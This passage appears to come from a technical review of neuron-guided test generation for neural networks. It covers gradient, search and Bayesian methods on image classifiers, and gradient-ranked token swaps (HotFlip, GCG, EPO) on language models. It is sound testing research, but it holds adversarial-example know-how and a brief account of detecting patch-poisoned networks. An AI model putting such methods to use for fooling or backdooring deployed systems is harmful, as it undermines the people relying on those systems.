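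Hashemifar and colleagues compared this with plain gradient ascent on the same kind of pathway, and counted the altered images that activated the pathway. The table shows results for the fewest targets they tried, one per layer on MNIST and ten on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Tarantula, plain | Tarantula, multi-stage | Ochiai, plain | Ochiai, multi-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST_1 | 56.0% | 91.1% | 11.0% | 1.3% |
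| MNIST_2 | 46.5% | 73.6% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| MNIST_3 | 10.6% | 81.8% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR_1 | 45.7% | 100.0% | 12.1% | 13.6% |
| CIFAR_2 | 54.6% | 99.9% | 26.0% | 5.4% |
| CIFAR_3 | 0.7% | 99.1% | 11.4% | 15.4% |

The multi-stage version did far better on neurons chosen with Tarantula, but made little difference or did worse on those chosen with Ochiai. This may be because Ochiai picked neurons that are rarely active, since a neuron that was critical on only a few images can easily have a high share of failures among them. These networks use ordinary ReLU, so a neuron whose weighted sum is well below zero has zero gradient. If the current target is stuck at zero, −a_l and |a_L − a_l| also cancel in the loss, so the step doesn't raise the earlier neurons either. DeepFault avoids this problem by using leaky ReLU.

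The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of working layer by layer, because the two versions used different step sizes and distance limits. On MNIST, the plain version had a limit of 0.5, half the range from black to white.

### Adding class scores to the objective

DeepFault and NP-SBFL do not use the network's answer when computing the gradient. Two earlier systems do, which makes them partly neuron-driven methods and partly direct attacks.

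DeepXplore, the system with which Pei and colleagues compare several networks, starts from an image that all of them place in the same class c, picks one network j at random, and changes the image to increase

Σ_{k≠j} F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ · F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ · aₙ(x)

Here F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k assigns to class c. The first term keeps the other networks predicting the original class, the second lowers network j's probability for that class, and the third increases the activation of a hidden neuron n that no test has activated so far. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the three terms. DeepXplore recomputes the gradient after every step and moves on to the next seed once the networks disagree.

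Pei and colleagues argue that the objective needs both halves. Activating new neurons may not cause many errors by itself, while pursuing disagreement alone may keep finding versions of the same fault. On this view, the neuron term adds variety, and the errors come mainly from the class-score term. In DeepFault, activating the chosen neurons is also meant to produce the errors.

DeepXplore restricts the kind of change it makes, with no general cap on how much each pixel can change. One setting makes the whole image lighter or darker, another covers a single rectangle, and a third adds small black patches like dirt on a lens. For Android apps, where the inputs are lists of features, it may only add entries to the manifest (the file that declares an app's permissions), so that the app keeps working.

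Such restrictions can determine whether an attack succeeds. In the two-pixel network, driving h2 requires darkening one pixel and brightening the other. If both must change by the same amount, DeepXplore's rule brightens both, because the mean of the gradient is positive. A change of 0.1 gives (0.7, 0.6), and the answer stays A.

Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *DLFuzz*, removed the need for several networks. (This is a different Guo from the one behind SUNTest.) Their tool borrows from fuzzing, a way of testing software by feeding it many altered inputs and keeping the promising ones for further changes. It increases

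Σ cᵢ − c + λ · Σ nⱼ

where c is the score of the network's original answer, the cᵢ are the scores of the classes that came next, and the nⱼ are the activations of the chosen neurons. By default there are four such classes and ten neurons. DLFuzz counts an error when the network's answer changes from the one it gave on the original image, so it relies on the assumption that the label has stayed the same.

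The tool can choose neurons that earlier tests activated often, ones they activated rarely, ones with large weights, or ones close to the activation threshold. All four strategies gave similar neuron coverage, though choosing often-activated neurons gave slightly more. An altered image that increases coverage and stays close to the original goes back into the queue as a new starting point.

Guo and colleagues compared DLFuzz with DeepXplore on three MNIST networks and three for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using 20 images per network. On average, they report:

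- 339% more adversarial inputs
- perturbations 90% smaller
- neuron coverage 2.9% higher
- 20% less time per adversarial input

ResNet50 is an exception to the last figure. DLFuzz took 59% longer on it because choosing among its roughly 94,000 neurons is slow.

The first two figures overstate DLFuzz's advantage. DLFuzz can produce several adversarial inputs from one seed, while DeepXplore moves on after the first. On the smallest MNIST network, DeepXplore produced 20 from 20 images and DLFuzz produced 47, which counts as 135% more even though DeepXplore succeeded on every seed. DeepXplore's perturbations are large partly by design, since changes in lighting and dirt on a lens are meant to be visible. Small perturbations do make it more likely that the original image's label still applies. Guo and colleagues checked all 366 of their adversarial inputs and found none whose identity had changed.

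The comparison doesn't show how much the neurons contributed. Without the neuron term, the objective is still a direct attack that lowers the original class's score and raises the scores of the closest other classes. Running DLFuzz with λ set to zero would have separated the effect of the neurons from that of the direct attack.

### Copying another image's activations

The methods so far raise a few neurons and let the rest do whatever they do. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, instead made a whole layer respond as it does to another image. *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) sets out the task as follows, for a source image I_s and a guide image I_g:

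minimise ‖φ_k(I) − φ_k(I_g)‖² subject to ‖I − I_s‖∞ < δ

Here φ_k(I) is the list of activations in layer k, and δ is the cap. Some activations have to rise and others have to fall.

In the two-pixel network, the guide (0.4, 0.7) gives h1 = 0.1 and h2 = 1.0, and the network outputs B. Moving the seed towards those activations under a cap of 0.1 leads to (0.5, 0.6), where h1 = 0.4 and h2 = 0.7. This halves the distance to the guide's activations, and the network now outputs B. Matching the guide works because it lowers h1, whereas driving both neurons upwards raised h1 and so failed.

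The objective contains no class label, but the guide image supplies the class. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that the method needs a guide image from a different class and a choice of layer, instead of the target label that other attacks need. The method's objective is also more closely tied to errors than DeepFault's. In a network where each layer takes its input only from the one before, an exact match to the guide at layer k would produce the same responses in every later layer, and so the same output. A close match makes this likely but does not guarantee it. Raising the activations of a handful of suspicious neurons, as DeepFault does, has no such implication for the output.

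*LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) generalises the idea by allowing any list of activations as the target, even one that doesn't come from a real image. The method follows the gradient of the squared distance between the current activations and the target, either in one direction or over repeated steps.

Neuron driving therefore looks like a special case of activation matching. Suppose the target list is the seed's own activations, with a few neurons in that layer raised by an equal amount. At the seed, the other neurons already match, so they contribute nothing to the gradient. The first step points in the same direction as DeepFault's mean gradient for the raised neurons. From the second step on, the methods differ, because matching also pulls the other neurons back toward their original activations. A tester could use this difference to find out whether the chosen neurons cause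 the error or whether it comes from others that the step disturbed.

### Stopping the gradient partway

Rashedi and Schupp cut the network off partway to make the computation cheaper. With all the target neurons in the last remaining layer, they repeat the step

X ← X + ε · ∂(Σ aₙ)/∂X

where X is a whole batch of images. In the main experiments there were five repetitions, with ε = 1. The layers after the cut take no part until the end, when the full network classifies the altered images.

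Cutting the network does not change the gradient of any neuron that remains, because a neuron's activation depends only on the layers before it. However, the tester loses access to deeper neurons. On MobileNetV3, the shallow cut left 464 parameters and took 12.3 seconds to produce 9,000 images, 6.70% of which reached the intended class. The deeper cut left 925,856 parameters and took 28.5 seconds, but 60.22% of its images reached the intended class.

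The step adds the gradients, whereas DeepFault averages them, and the printed algorithm has neither a cap nor clipping, so targeting more neurons can change the image more. When Rashedi and Schupp went from 10 to 50 neurons on a LeNet trained on MNIST, the share assigned to the intended class rose from 0.64% to 24.13%, but the extra neurons and the larger step may both have contributed. Running times across their models rose by a factor of roughly 2 to 3.5. Computing a single gradient of the sum should take about the same time for any number of neurons in the layer, so the program may not fully use this shortcut.

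They also timed the method against DeepFault and FGSM on two MNIST networks, one with eight layers of 20 neurons and one with ten layers of 100. Each cell gives the result for the smaller network first.

| Method | 100 inputs | 9,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Cut network | 1.02 s / 1.16 s | 1.06 s / 1.25 s |
| DeepFault | 3.53 s / 5.59 s | 322.24 s / 494.94 s |
| FGSM | 0.02 s / 0.02 s | 1.68 s / 1.77 s |

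The cut network is about 300 to 400 times faster than DeepFault on 9,000 inputs, but most of that speedup probably comes from better programming rather than the cut. The cut network's time hardly changes between 100 and 9,000 inputs, which suggests that it processes them together after about a second of preparation. DeepFault's time grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Rashedi and Schupp had also moved the DeepFault program to a newer software library themselves. FGSM uses the whole network and still finishes in under 2 seconds, so the cut can save at most a fraction of a second here.

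The stronger reason to cut the network is to save memory. Computing a gradient requires storing the results of every layer it passes back through, and a shorter network has fewer layers. For 1,000 inputs on MobileNetV3 and SqueezeNet, the cut version peaked at 2,106 MiB of graphics memory, compared with 6,414 MiB for FGSM. FGSM ran out of memory on larger sets, though a tester could also split the images into smaller batches, since FGSM treats each image separately.

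The cut version saved memory but took longer, roughly 550 seconds for the two networks compared with roughly 100 for FGSM. The longer time is hard to reconcile with the 12 to 30 seconds that Rashedi and Schupp report for 9,000 inputs on the same networks, unless it includes loading the data and building the hit spectra.

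## Changing an input by mutation and search

A tester can also raise the target neurons without a gradient, by trying out changes and keeping the ones that help. The loop runs as follows:

1. Change the seed input in some way, for example by rotating it slightly. Such a change is a mutation.
2. Run the network on the new image.
3. If the network's answer differs from its answer on the seed, save the image as a failure.
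4. Otherwise, compute the image's fitness, a number that is high when the image looks promising, for instance because the target neurons respond strongly to it. If the fitness beats the best so far, continue from this image. If not, discard it.
5. Repeat until the budget of network runs is gone.

In the two-pixel network above, suppose the fitness is h2, which is 0.4 at the seed (0.6, 0.5). Brightening both pixels by 0.1 raises h2 to 0.5, so the loop keeps (0.7, 0.6), although the answer is still A. Darkening pixel b by 0.1 then lowers h2 to 0.3, so the loop discards that image. Darkening pixel a instead gives (0.6, 0.6), where B scores 0.9 and A scores 0.6, so the search has found a failure. The search needed three mutated images, while gradient ascent on h2 needed only one.

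The gap widens as the image gets larger. The made-up neuron has 784 inputs with an average weight of 0.05, and its weighted sum rose by 3.9 when every pixel moved by 0.1 in its best direction. If each pixel moves by 0.1 in a random direction, the sum typically changes by only about 0.1 × 0.05 × √784 = 0.14, and is as likely to fall as to rise. Search therefore works best when it chooses among a few structured changes rather than changing individual pixels.

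In return, the tester can use changes that gradient ascent would never produce. Following the gradient of each pixel adds faint noise rather than rotating or blurring the image. A tester could compute a gradient for the angle of rotation, but would have to program this separately for each kind of change, whereas with search the tester only has to apply the change. Search can also get past a zero gradient, because a large mutation, such as moving a digit three pixels to the left, may switch on an inactive ReLU neuron. Guo and colleagues add that inputs made with small gradients tend to resemble one another, which is a drawback if they are used as new training data.

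### How SUNTest searches

SUNTest targets the most suspicious tenth of the neurons in one layer near the output. This was 12 to 51 neurons in the networks that Guo and colleagues tested.

The search begins with 200 test images that the network classifies correctly. Guo and colleagues compared six ways of picking them:

- Random selection.
- DeepGini, which takes the images on which the network's class probabilities are most evenly spread, so that it is least sure of its answer.
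- MCP, which groups images by their two most probable classes and picks evenly from the groups.
- KM and BE, which both come from RobOT and look at how high the loss can get near an image. KM picks evenly across the range, and BE combines the two extremes.
- MOON, an earlier method of their own, which looks for seeds that activate suspicious neurons and also differ from one another.

Four of the ten mutation operators work on pixels. They set random pixels to arbitrary values, turn random pixels black or white, or add one of two kinds of random noise. The other six change the image as a whole by shifting it, rotating it, adjusting its brightness or applying one of three blurs. The printed algorithm never checks how far an image has moved from its seed, so the number of rounds limits the total change. Guo and colleagues set this number at five because more rounds would alter what the image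 shows and fewer would hardly change it.

SUNTest's fitness is the sum of two parts. The first is the summed output of a random 80% of the suspicious neurons. If the tool draws a new 80% for every image, as the formula suggests, an image can score higher than the previous one by chance. Suppose five suspicious neurons have outputs 5, 1, 1, 1 and 1. For the same image, the sum is 4 if the first neuron is left out and 8 if any other is.

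The second part rewards images that differ from the failures already found. For an image x and the set R of earlier failures, it is

g(x) = min over y in R of | Σ φᵢ(x) − Σ φᵢ(y) |

where φᵢ is the output of neuron i and the sums run over the whole layer. As printed, the formula adds up each image's outputs before comparing them. Two images that activate entirely different neurons, say (3, 0) and (0, 3), therefore count as identical, even though the usual distance between those lists is 4.2. If the program follows the formula, this is a weak measure of diversity. It also overlaps with the first part, since raising the suspicious neurons changes the total for the layer.

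SUNTest learns which operators to prefer. The reward of an operator is

(fault types found / times chosen) × (fitness improvements / times chosen)

A fault type is a pair of true and predicted labels, such as a 3 that the network classifies as a 5, so ten classes allow 90 types. An operator that has been used ten times, producing three fault types and improving the fitness five times, scores 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. An operator that caused errors but never improved the fitness would score zero.

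The tool ranks the operators by reward and moves between them with a rule from Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of random sampling methods in which each choice depends only on the one before. With ten operators, the probability of accepting a move from rank r to rank s is

min(1, 0.9^(s − r))

The tool always accepts a move to a better-ranked operator, and it accepts a move from the first-ranked operator to the last 39% of the time. If it proposes all operators equally often and the ranking stays fixed, it eventually picks the best one about 15% of the time and the worst about 6%, compared with 10% each under random choice. The actual preference is probably even weaker, since the chain restarts from a random operator for every seed and runs for only five rounds.

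### What SUNTest found

Guo and colleagues generated images for the same eight networks they had used to compare thresholds. The networks have between 108,000 and 15 million parameters, with two for each of four image sets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, which contains street photographs of house numbers. They compared SUNTest with three gradient-based tools: DLFuzz; ADAPT, which adjusts its choice of neurons as it runs to raise coverage; and RobOT, which uses measures based on the loss. With 200 seeds and five rounds each, a tool could record at most 1,000 failures per network, and no published count exceeds that. The table averages the results over the eight networks.

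| Tool | Failures, random seeds | Failures, DeepGini seeds | Failures, all six seed methods | Fault types, all six | Accuracy gain after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLFuzz | 593 | 944 | 671 | 138 | 11.6 points |
| ADAPT | 341 | 787 | 461 | 107 | 8.7 points |
| RobOT | 583 | 900 | 654 | 86 | 9.8 points |
| SUNTest | 751 | 814 | 771 | 167 | 13.1 points |

SUNTest found the most failures overall, but the choice of seeds made a bigger difference than the choice of tool. Giving DLFuzz uncertain seeds instead of random ones raised its failure count by 351, to near the maximum, and put it well ahead of SUNTest. An uncertain seed probably lies close to the point where the network's answer changes. A gradient shows how to move the seed towards that point, while a rotation or a blur may move it away.

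SUNTest's advantage in fault types is more robust, because it held on average with all six kinds of seed. SUNTest found an average of 80.9 more types than RobOT, but about three quarters of that lead comes from the two CIFAR-100 networks, where 100 classes allow 9,900 types. On the other six networks, it led RobOT by 28 types on average and DLFuzz by 13. Much of the advantage could be due to SUNTest's operators, since none of the rivals rotates or blurs images. Its images were also the furthest of the four from real ones by a standard measure, so some of the failures it found may be images whose labels no longer apply.

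For the retraining test, Guo and colleagues added each tool's failures to the original training data and trained the networks for five more passes through the data. They measured accuracy on test images that had not served as seeds, mixed with adversarial images from FGSM and similar attacks. SUNTest's largest lead, 8.04 percentage points, was over ADAPT on a CIFAR-10 network. Its average lead over DLFuzz was 1.5 points, and DLFuzz did better on both MNIST networks. Each tool contributed all the failures it had found, so the amount of new data also differed. On one MNIST network, SUNTest supplied 628 images and ADAPT supplied 70.

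Retraining improved accuracy mainly on the adversarial images. For the larger CIFAR-100 network, retraining with SUNTest's images raised accuracy by 22.0 points on a fully adversarial test set but only 1.7 points on a set that was 80% ordinary images. The adversarial 20% of the second set would by itself have raised accuracy by 4.4 points, so accuracy on the ordinary images must have fallen by about 3.4 points. By the same calculation, it fell by 3.6 points on one of the SVHN networks. With DLFuzz's images, accuracy on ordinary images rose by about 1 point on the same CIFAR-100 network and fell by 0.7 points on the same SVHN network. Training on rotated and blurred images may make a network more accurate on adversarial noise but less accurate on clean images.

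SUNTest took 9 to 15 minutes per network to generate the images. ADAPT and RobOT took less than 6 minutes, and DLFuzz took between 42 minutes and 16 hours. SUNTest also has to find its suspicious neurons first, which took half an hour to nearly three hours but is only needed once per network.

### Whether the suspicious neurons help

To find out which parts of SUNTest matter, Guo and colleagues removed or replaced them one at a time.

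| Version | Average accuracy gain after retraining |
|---|---|
| Full method | 13.06 points |
| Fitness from suspicious neurons only | 12.78 points |
| Fitness from diversity only | 12.74 points |
| Operators chosen at random | 12.32 points |
| Random neurons in place of suspicious ones | 11.45 points |

Replacing the suspicious neurons with random ones caused a drop of 1.6 points and led to significantly fewer failures on all eight networks. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that suspicious neurons are useful for guiding the search. However, removing the neurons from the fitness altogether caused a drop of only 0.3 points. Random neurons were therefore worse than none, perhaps because their summed outputs outweighed the diversity term. The result supports choosing neurons carefully if one drives them at all, but it is weak evidence for driving them.

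The failure counts give somewhat more support to using suspicious neurons. Guo and colleagues compared failures and fault types separately on each of the eight networks, for 16 comparisons in total. The version that used only suspicious neurons beat the version that used only diversity in 11 of them.

### DeepSensor: exciting neurons tied to the loss

A suspiciousness score measures how often a neuron is active when the network makes an error. DeepSensor, the tool Jin, Chen and colleagues (2022) present in *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors*, instead measures how much each neuron contributes to the error. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it.

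The joint result here is the change in the network's loss when a small perturbation is added to an image. To find out what a neuron contributes, one sets its output to zero and sees how the change in loss differs. The answer depends on which other neurons are working at the time, so the Shapley value averages over all the possibilities:

ψ(n) = Σ over groups s containing n of [(|s| − 1)! (N − |s|)! / N!] · [v(s) − v(s without n)]

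Here N is the number of neurons, |s| is the number in the group s, and v(s) is the change in loss when only the neurons in s are working. Suppose a network has two neurons, P and Q, and the perturbation raises the loss by 0.2 with P alone, 0.1 with Q alone and 0.7 with both. P adds 0.2 on its own and 0.6 when it joins Q, so its value is the average, 0.4. Q adds 0.1 on its own and 0.5 when it joins P, so its value is 0.3. The two values add up to 0.7, the whole change in loss.

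A neuron counts as "excitable" if its value exceeds a threshold, normally 0.5. An image's fitness is the share of the network's neurons that are excitable for it.

DeepSensor is more like a direct attack than it first appears, because the contributions of all the neurons add up to the rise in the loss. An image with large contributions from many neurons will therefore usually have a high loss. Jin and colleagues found more errors when they required a larger share of excitable neurons. They took this as support for their idea, but it would also be expected if the fitness were a rough proxy for the loss.

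The formula cannot be computed exactly on a real network. LeNet-5, one of the smallest networks tested, has 268 neurons and therefore about 10⁸⁰ groups. DeepSensor produced a test image for it in about 2.6 seconds, so the program must approximate the values, although the description of the method gives only the exact formula. Either the program also rescales the values, or large negative contributions cancel most of the positive ones. In one example, 37% of the 12,426 neurons in a VGG16 network were excitable. If each contributed more than 0.5, those neurons alone would raise the loss by over 2,000. A loss of 20 already means the network gives the correct label a probability of two in a billion.

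To find images with high fitness, DeepSensor uses particle swarm optimisation. It keeps 100 altered versions of the seed, called particles, and each has a position x (its pixel values) and a velocity v (the change it is about to make). In every round the particle moves by

v ← w·v + 2r₁(p − x) + 2r₂(g − x)

x ← x + v

where p is the best position that this particle has found, g is the best that any particle has found, and r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1. The particle partly keeps its course and partly turns towards the two best positions. For one pixel with x = 0.50, v = 0.02, p = 0.52 and g = 0.55, a weight w of 0.4 and both random numbers at 0.5, the new velocity is 0.008 + 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.078. The pixel moves to 0.578, past both of the best values, so the swarm also explores beyond them.

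The weight w normally starts high and falls, so the swarm searches widely at first and settles later. Jin and colleagues list a starting value of 0.4 and a final value of 0.9, which does the opposite, unless they swapped the two in the text. They report that other search algorithms found similar numbers of errors, so the details of the search may not matter much. Neither the fitness function nor the movement rule keeps a particle close to its seed, and they judged closeness by looking at the results.

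DeepSensor was compared with DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepHunter on seven image networks. It recorded between 13,042 and 18,771 errors per network from 1,000 seeds and 20 rounds. That was at most 4% more than DeepHunter, a fuzzing tool guided by coverage, and on LeNet-5 the difference was 26 errors in over 18,000. DeepSensor's errors were more varied, with 15 to 31% more wrong classes per seed. But it was slower, taking 1,377 seconds for 100 images on ResNet-50 compared with an average of 1,084 for the other tools.

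The difference was much bigger on networks that Jin and colleagues had deliberately corrupted by stamping small patches on 10 to 30% of the training images and giving all of those images the same label. On these networks, DeepSensor's 1,000 test images triggered 511 to 784 errors, while no other tool triggered more than 204. This could mean that the search finds the neurons that respond to the patch.

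But the counts for the other tools are strangely low. DeepXplore triggered 894 errors on an ordinary LeNet-5 and only 74 on one with spoiled training data, although the two networks were about equally accurate. Jin and colleagues may have counted only errors in favour of the spoiled class. In that case, the result shows that DeepSensor is good at finding one planted fault, which is useful, but not that it finds five times as many errors in general.

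On LeNet-5 and VGG16, the ten most excitable neurons in DeepSensor's search included nearly all of those excited by adversarial images from PGD and two other direct attacks. The neurons excited by the three attacks differed more from one attack to another. DeepSensor therefore seems to cover the routes that direct attacks use, which is consistent with its fitness function being built from the loss.

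### Searching among plausible images

DeepSensor's particles can move to any combination of pixel values, and most combinations look like noise. A tester can avoid this by searching inside a generative model, a network trained to turn a short list of numbers, called the latent code, into a realistic image. The tester finds the code that reproduces the seed, changes it slightly, generates a new image from it and runs the classifier on that image. The search can use the same fitness functions as before, including those based on target neurons.

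A small change to the code might make a handwritten 4 more slanted or its strokes thicker. This could change many pixels by enough to exceed any reasonable cap on pixel differences, but the image still looks handwritten. The search gives up closeness in pixels for plausibility, and it can only find failures on images that the generative model can produce.

A plausible image may no longer fit its seed's label. Some codes between those for a 4 and a 9 produce realistic 4s and others produce realistic 9s, so a search that starts from a 4 and continues until the classifier outputs 9 may produce a real 9. Assuming that the new image keeps its seed's label is therefore less safe here than under a tight cap on changes to the image, and a person may have to check the results.

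### Predicting which mutation will work

The methods described so far have to run the network on every mutation to evaluate it. Duan, Che and Yang (2026), in *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes*, add a second model that needs less computation and predicts a mutation's fitness before the network is run on it. Their tool, BayesWarp, also changes where the mutations go.

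It first computes a saliency map, which estimates how much each pixel influences the network's decision. It keeps the top 10% of pixels, draws boxes around the clusters they form, merges nearby boxes, and mutates only the area inside them, which can cover up to 60% of the image. A coarse grid covers this area, and each cell holds a single number that brightens or darkens that part of the image, with smooth transitions between cells. The grid has one cell for MNIST, four for CIFAR-10 and sixteen for ImageNet.

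Because there are so few numbers to choose, a statistical model called a Gaussian process can learn from earlier mutations to predict the fitness μ of a proposed one, with an uncertainty σ. In each round, BayesWarp draws 32 random proposals and runs the network only on the one with the highest μ + σ. A proposal with a predicted fitness of 0.2 and an uncertainty of 0.3 is chosen over one with 0.3 and 0.05, because it might turn out much better and the model will learn more from it either way. If a mutation hardly changes the fitness, the tool adds random noise to keep the search from stalling.

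The fitness involves no hidden neurons. BayesWarp picks a wrong class as its target and computes

f = λ·c_t − (1 − λ)·c_o, with λ = c_t / (c_t + c_o)

where c_t is the network's probability for the target class and c_o its probability for the original one. Duan and colleagues describe λ as an adaptive weight that first suppresses the original class and later promotes the target. But putting λ into the formula gives (c_t² − c_o²) / (c_t + c_o), which is just c_t − c_o. The weight cancels out, and what remains is the objective of an ordinary direct attack.

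BayesWarp finds varied failures because it limits the runs for each target class. After a failure, it keeps searching for more of the same kind until it reaches that limit, then returns to the seed and targets the next most probable class. On the two CIFAR-10 networks, its best version reached about eight of the nine possible wrong classes per seed.

Duan and colleagues gave every tool 10,000 mutations for each of 100 seeds. Besides SUNTest, they tested NSGen, which they say is guided by patterns of neuron activation and has safeguards to preserve what an image shows. The failure counts below are for CIFAR-10, rounded to the nearest ten and presumably averaged per seed. BayesWarp's three versions differ in how they compute the saliency map.

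| Network | SUNTest | NSGen | BayesWarp, weakest version | BayesWarp, strongest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 2,090 | 4,120 | 4,220 | 4,750 |
| ResNet18 | 1,980 | 4,090 | 4,600 | 5,260 |

NSGen found about twice as many failures as SUNTest and, on VGG16, nearly as many as the weakest version of BayesWarp. A search guided by neurons can therefore come close to one guided by class probabilities, although the search guided by probabilities still found more failures.

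SUNTest's poor results may be partly due to the experimental set-up. When Guo and colleagues tested it on a LeNet-5 with random seeds, 59% of its mutations caused an error, while Duan and colleagues recorded only about 16% on their LeNet-5. Duan and colleagues took their seeds from the training images, which a network usually classifies more confidently than test images. They also warn that some of their comparisons are only for reference, because they ran certain tools with the settings from the original papers.

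BayesWarp counts any change of answer as a failure, and Duan and colleagues acknowledge that this measures how stable the network's decisions are, not whether they are correct. Their rule for pixel values lets a pixel fall outside the valid range by up to a tenth of that range, which produces images no camera could record.

In tests of BayesWarp's components, mutating the whole image instead of the salient regions cut the number of failures by 40 to 53%, which is good evidence that the choice of region matters. Replacing the predictive model with random choices reportedly cut it by 95%. But on all six networks, the count without the model equals 5% of the full count to the last printed digit, for example 237.6 against 4,752.0 and 263.2 against 5,264.6. Separate experiments are very unlikely to agree so closely, so these figures can't establish how much the predictions help.

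## Driving chosen activations by editing text

Gradient ascent can adjust an image's pixels by small amounts, but it has no direct equivalent for text. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and the smallest available change is to swap one token for another. A tester could follow the gradient in the numbers that represent a token inside the network, but the result usually doesn't match any real token, and replacing it with the nearest one can lose most of the gain in activation.

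A single swap can also change the correct answer. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) give the example of replacing "good" with "bad" in "this was a good movie". A sentiment classifier should change its answer after this swap.

### Ranking token swaps with a gradient

HotFlip uses the gradient to estimate what each swap would do, without taking a small step. It writes each token as a list with one entry per token in the vocabulary, where the entry for the token itself is 1 and all the others are 0. The network can compute a gradient for every entry in this list, although no real text contains half of one token and half of another. The estimated effect of replacing token a with token b at position i is

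change in J ≈ ∂J/∂xᵢ,b − ∂J/∂xᵢ,a

where xᵢ,b is the entry for token b at position i. In HotFlip, J is the loss, which makes it a direct attack. If J is the activation of a target neuron, the same formula ranks the swaps that might raise that neuron.

One backward pass gives the estimates for every token at every position. For a text of 12 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, trying every swap would take about 600,000 runs of the network.

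The estimate assumes that the activation's slope at the current token stays the same all the way to the new token, which may be far away. Suppose the network represents each word by two numbers, and a neuron's activation is their product. The current word is "film", at (1, 1), so the activation is 1 and its slope is 1 in both directions.

| Replacement | Numbers | Estimated change | Actual change |
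|---|---|---|---|
| movie | (2, 1) | +1 | +1 |
| story | (4, 0) | +2 | −1 |
| song | (−1, −2) | −5 | +1 |

The gradient ranks "story" first, although that word lowers the activation, and ranks "song" last, although it works as well as "movie". Methods that drive activations therefore use the gradient only to make a shortlist, then run the network on some of the candidates.

Ebrahimi and colleagues mostly changed single characters, which rarely alters what a reader understands. They attacked a network that sorts news stories into four topics. Turning "mood" into "mooP" in a story about Soweto changed the network's answer from world news (57% confidence) to science and technology (95%). The attack changed 4.18% of the characters on average. People sorting the same kind of stories got 87.49% of the originals right and 85.71% of the altered ones.

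Swapping whole words was much harder. To preserve the meaning, Ebrahimi and colleagues required the new word to be the same part of speech as the old one and to have a similar embedding, the list of numbers the network uses to represent a word. They also excluded common function words. With these limits, they could fool a sentiment classifier on only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly.

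### Evolutionary prompt optimisation

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, use token-swap gradients to write short texts that strongly activate a chosen neuron. They build on Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search that shortlists tokens by gradient, tries some of them and keeps the best text. GCG usually produces gibberish, because nothing in it favours readable text. Their method, evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO), adds a penalty for this and maximises

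f(t) − λ · H(t)

where f(t) is the activation on text t, H(t) is the text's cross-entropy and λ sets how much fluency counts.

Cross-entropy measures how badly a language model predicts a text. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each token, averaged over the tokens. If every token had a probability of 1 in 40, the cross-entropy would be 3.7, which is also the average for 12-token extracts from the Pile, a large collection of training text. The standard deviation for those extracts is 1.1, so Thompson and colleagues treat anything below 6 as reasonably ordinary text. They often report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the cross-entropy, or 40 in this example.

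The best value of λ differs from neuron to neuron, so EPO uses eight values between 0.1 and 10 at once:

1. Start with eight texts of 12 random tokens.
2. For each text, use the gradient to list the 512 most promising tokens at every position.
3. Make 32 variants of each text, each with one token replaced by one from the list.
4. Run the model on all 256 variants and keep the best one for each value of λ.
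5. Repeat 300 times. Every 30 rounds, discard all but one text, which helps the search out of dead ends.

EPO returns a Pareto frontier, a set of best compromises between activation and fluency in which no text is both less activating and less fluent than another. The table shows three of the seven texts it found for a neuron in layer 12 of Pythia-12B, an open language model with 12 billion parameters. For each text, the last column gives a value of λ at which it scores highest among the seven.

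| Text | Activation | Cross-entropy | Best at λ = |
|---|---|---|---|
| KESTON has not escaped entirely un | 4.61 | 4.05 | 1 |
| TeV. Yet our own modest on was not entirely escaped un | 6.32 | 7.17 | 0.3 |
| WESTINGTON ration per-It hardware not escaped entirely un | 6.75 | 8.69 | 0.1 |

Even the first text is only fluent in the sense that a language model finds it fairly predictable.

The search can find triggers that are rare in ordinary text. One neuron in layer 10 responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.", and EPO also found the misspelling "exmaple" and odd combinations such as "example f.ie.". But the results depend heavily on chance. Across 60 runs on this neuron, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2.

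For random directions in the model's activations, EPO reached higher values than a scan of 100 million tokens from the Pile. When EPO's texts had to stay below a cross-entropy of 6, the scan did slightly better, so much of EPO's advantage on these targets came from text that people would be unlikely to write.

EPO does not need a seed input. A tester can supply the starting text, but the objective does not penalize moving away from it, and 300 rounds are enough to replace all 12 tokens many times over.

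### ContextBench

Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) built *ContextBench* to test how well such methods can modify a passage while keeping it fluent. The benchmark has 715 tasks of three kinds, which differ in how much of an original passage the method is given.

In 205 tasks, the aim is to activate a chosen feature from a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of mostly zeros. Researchers use sparse autoencoders because a single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, while an entry in the longer list ideally responds to one. EPO starts these tasks from random web text, and the result doesn't have to resemble that text.

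Graham and colleagues compared EPO and GCG with GPT-4o, which they gave a description of the feature and some texts that activate it. They also added two versions of EPO. EPO-Assist gives GPT-4o the current texts every 50 rounds and adds the model's suggestions to the pool. EPO-Inpainting freezes the tokens that activate the feature most, along with some random others, and uses a second language model to rewrite the rest.

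The table covers the 102 features from Gemma-2-2B, the smaller of two language models. An activation of 1 equals the highest value recorded on a corpus of ordinary text. The averages include only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, because texts with lower values are often repetitive.

| Source of text | Mean activation | Share of texts between 3 and 9 |
|---|---|---|
| EPO | 3.11 | 90% |
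| EPO-Assist | 3.56 | 86% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 3.79 | 86% |
| GCG | 2.11 | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 43% |
| Corpus examples | 0.85 | 79% |

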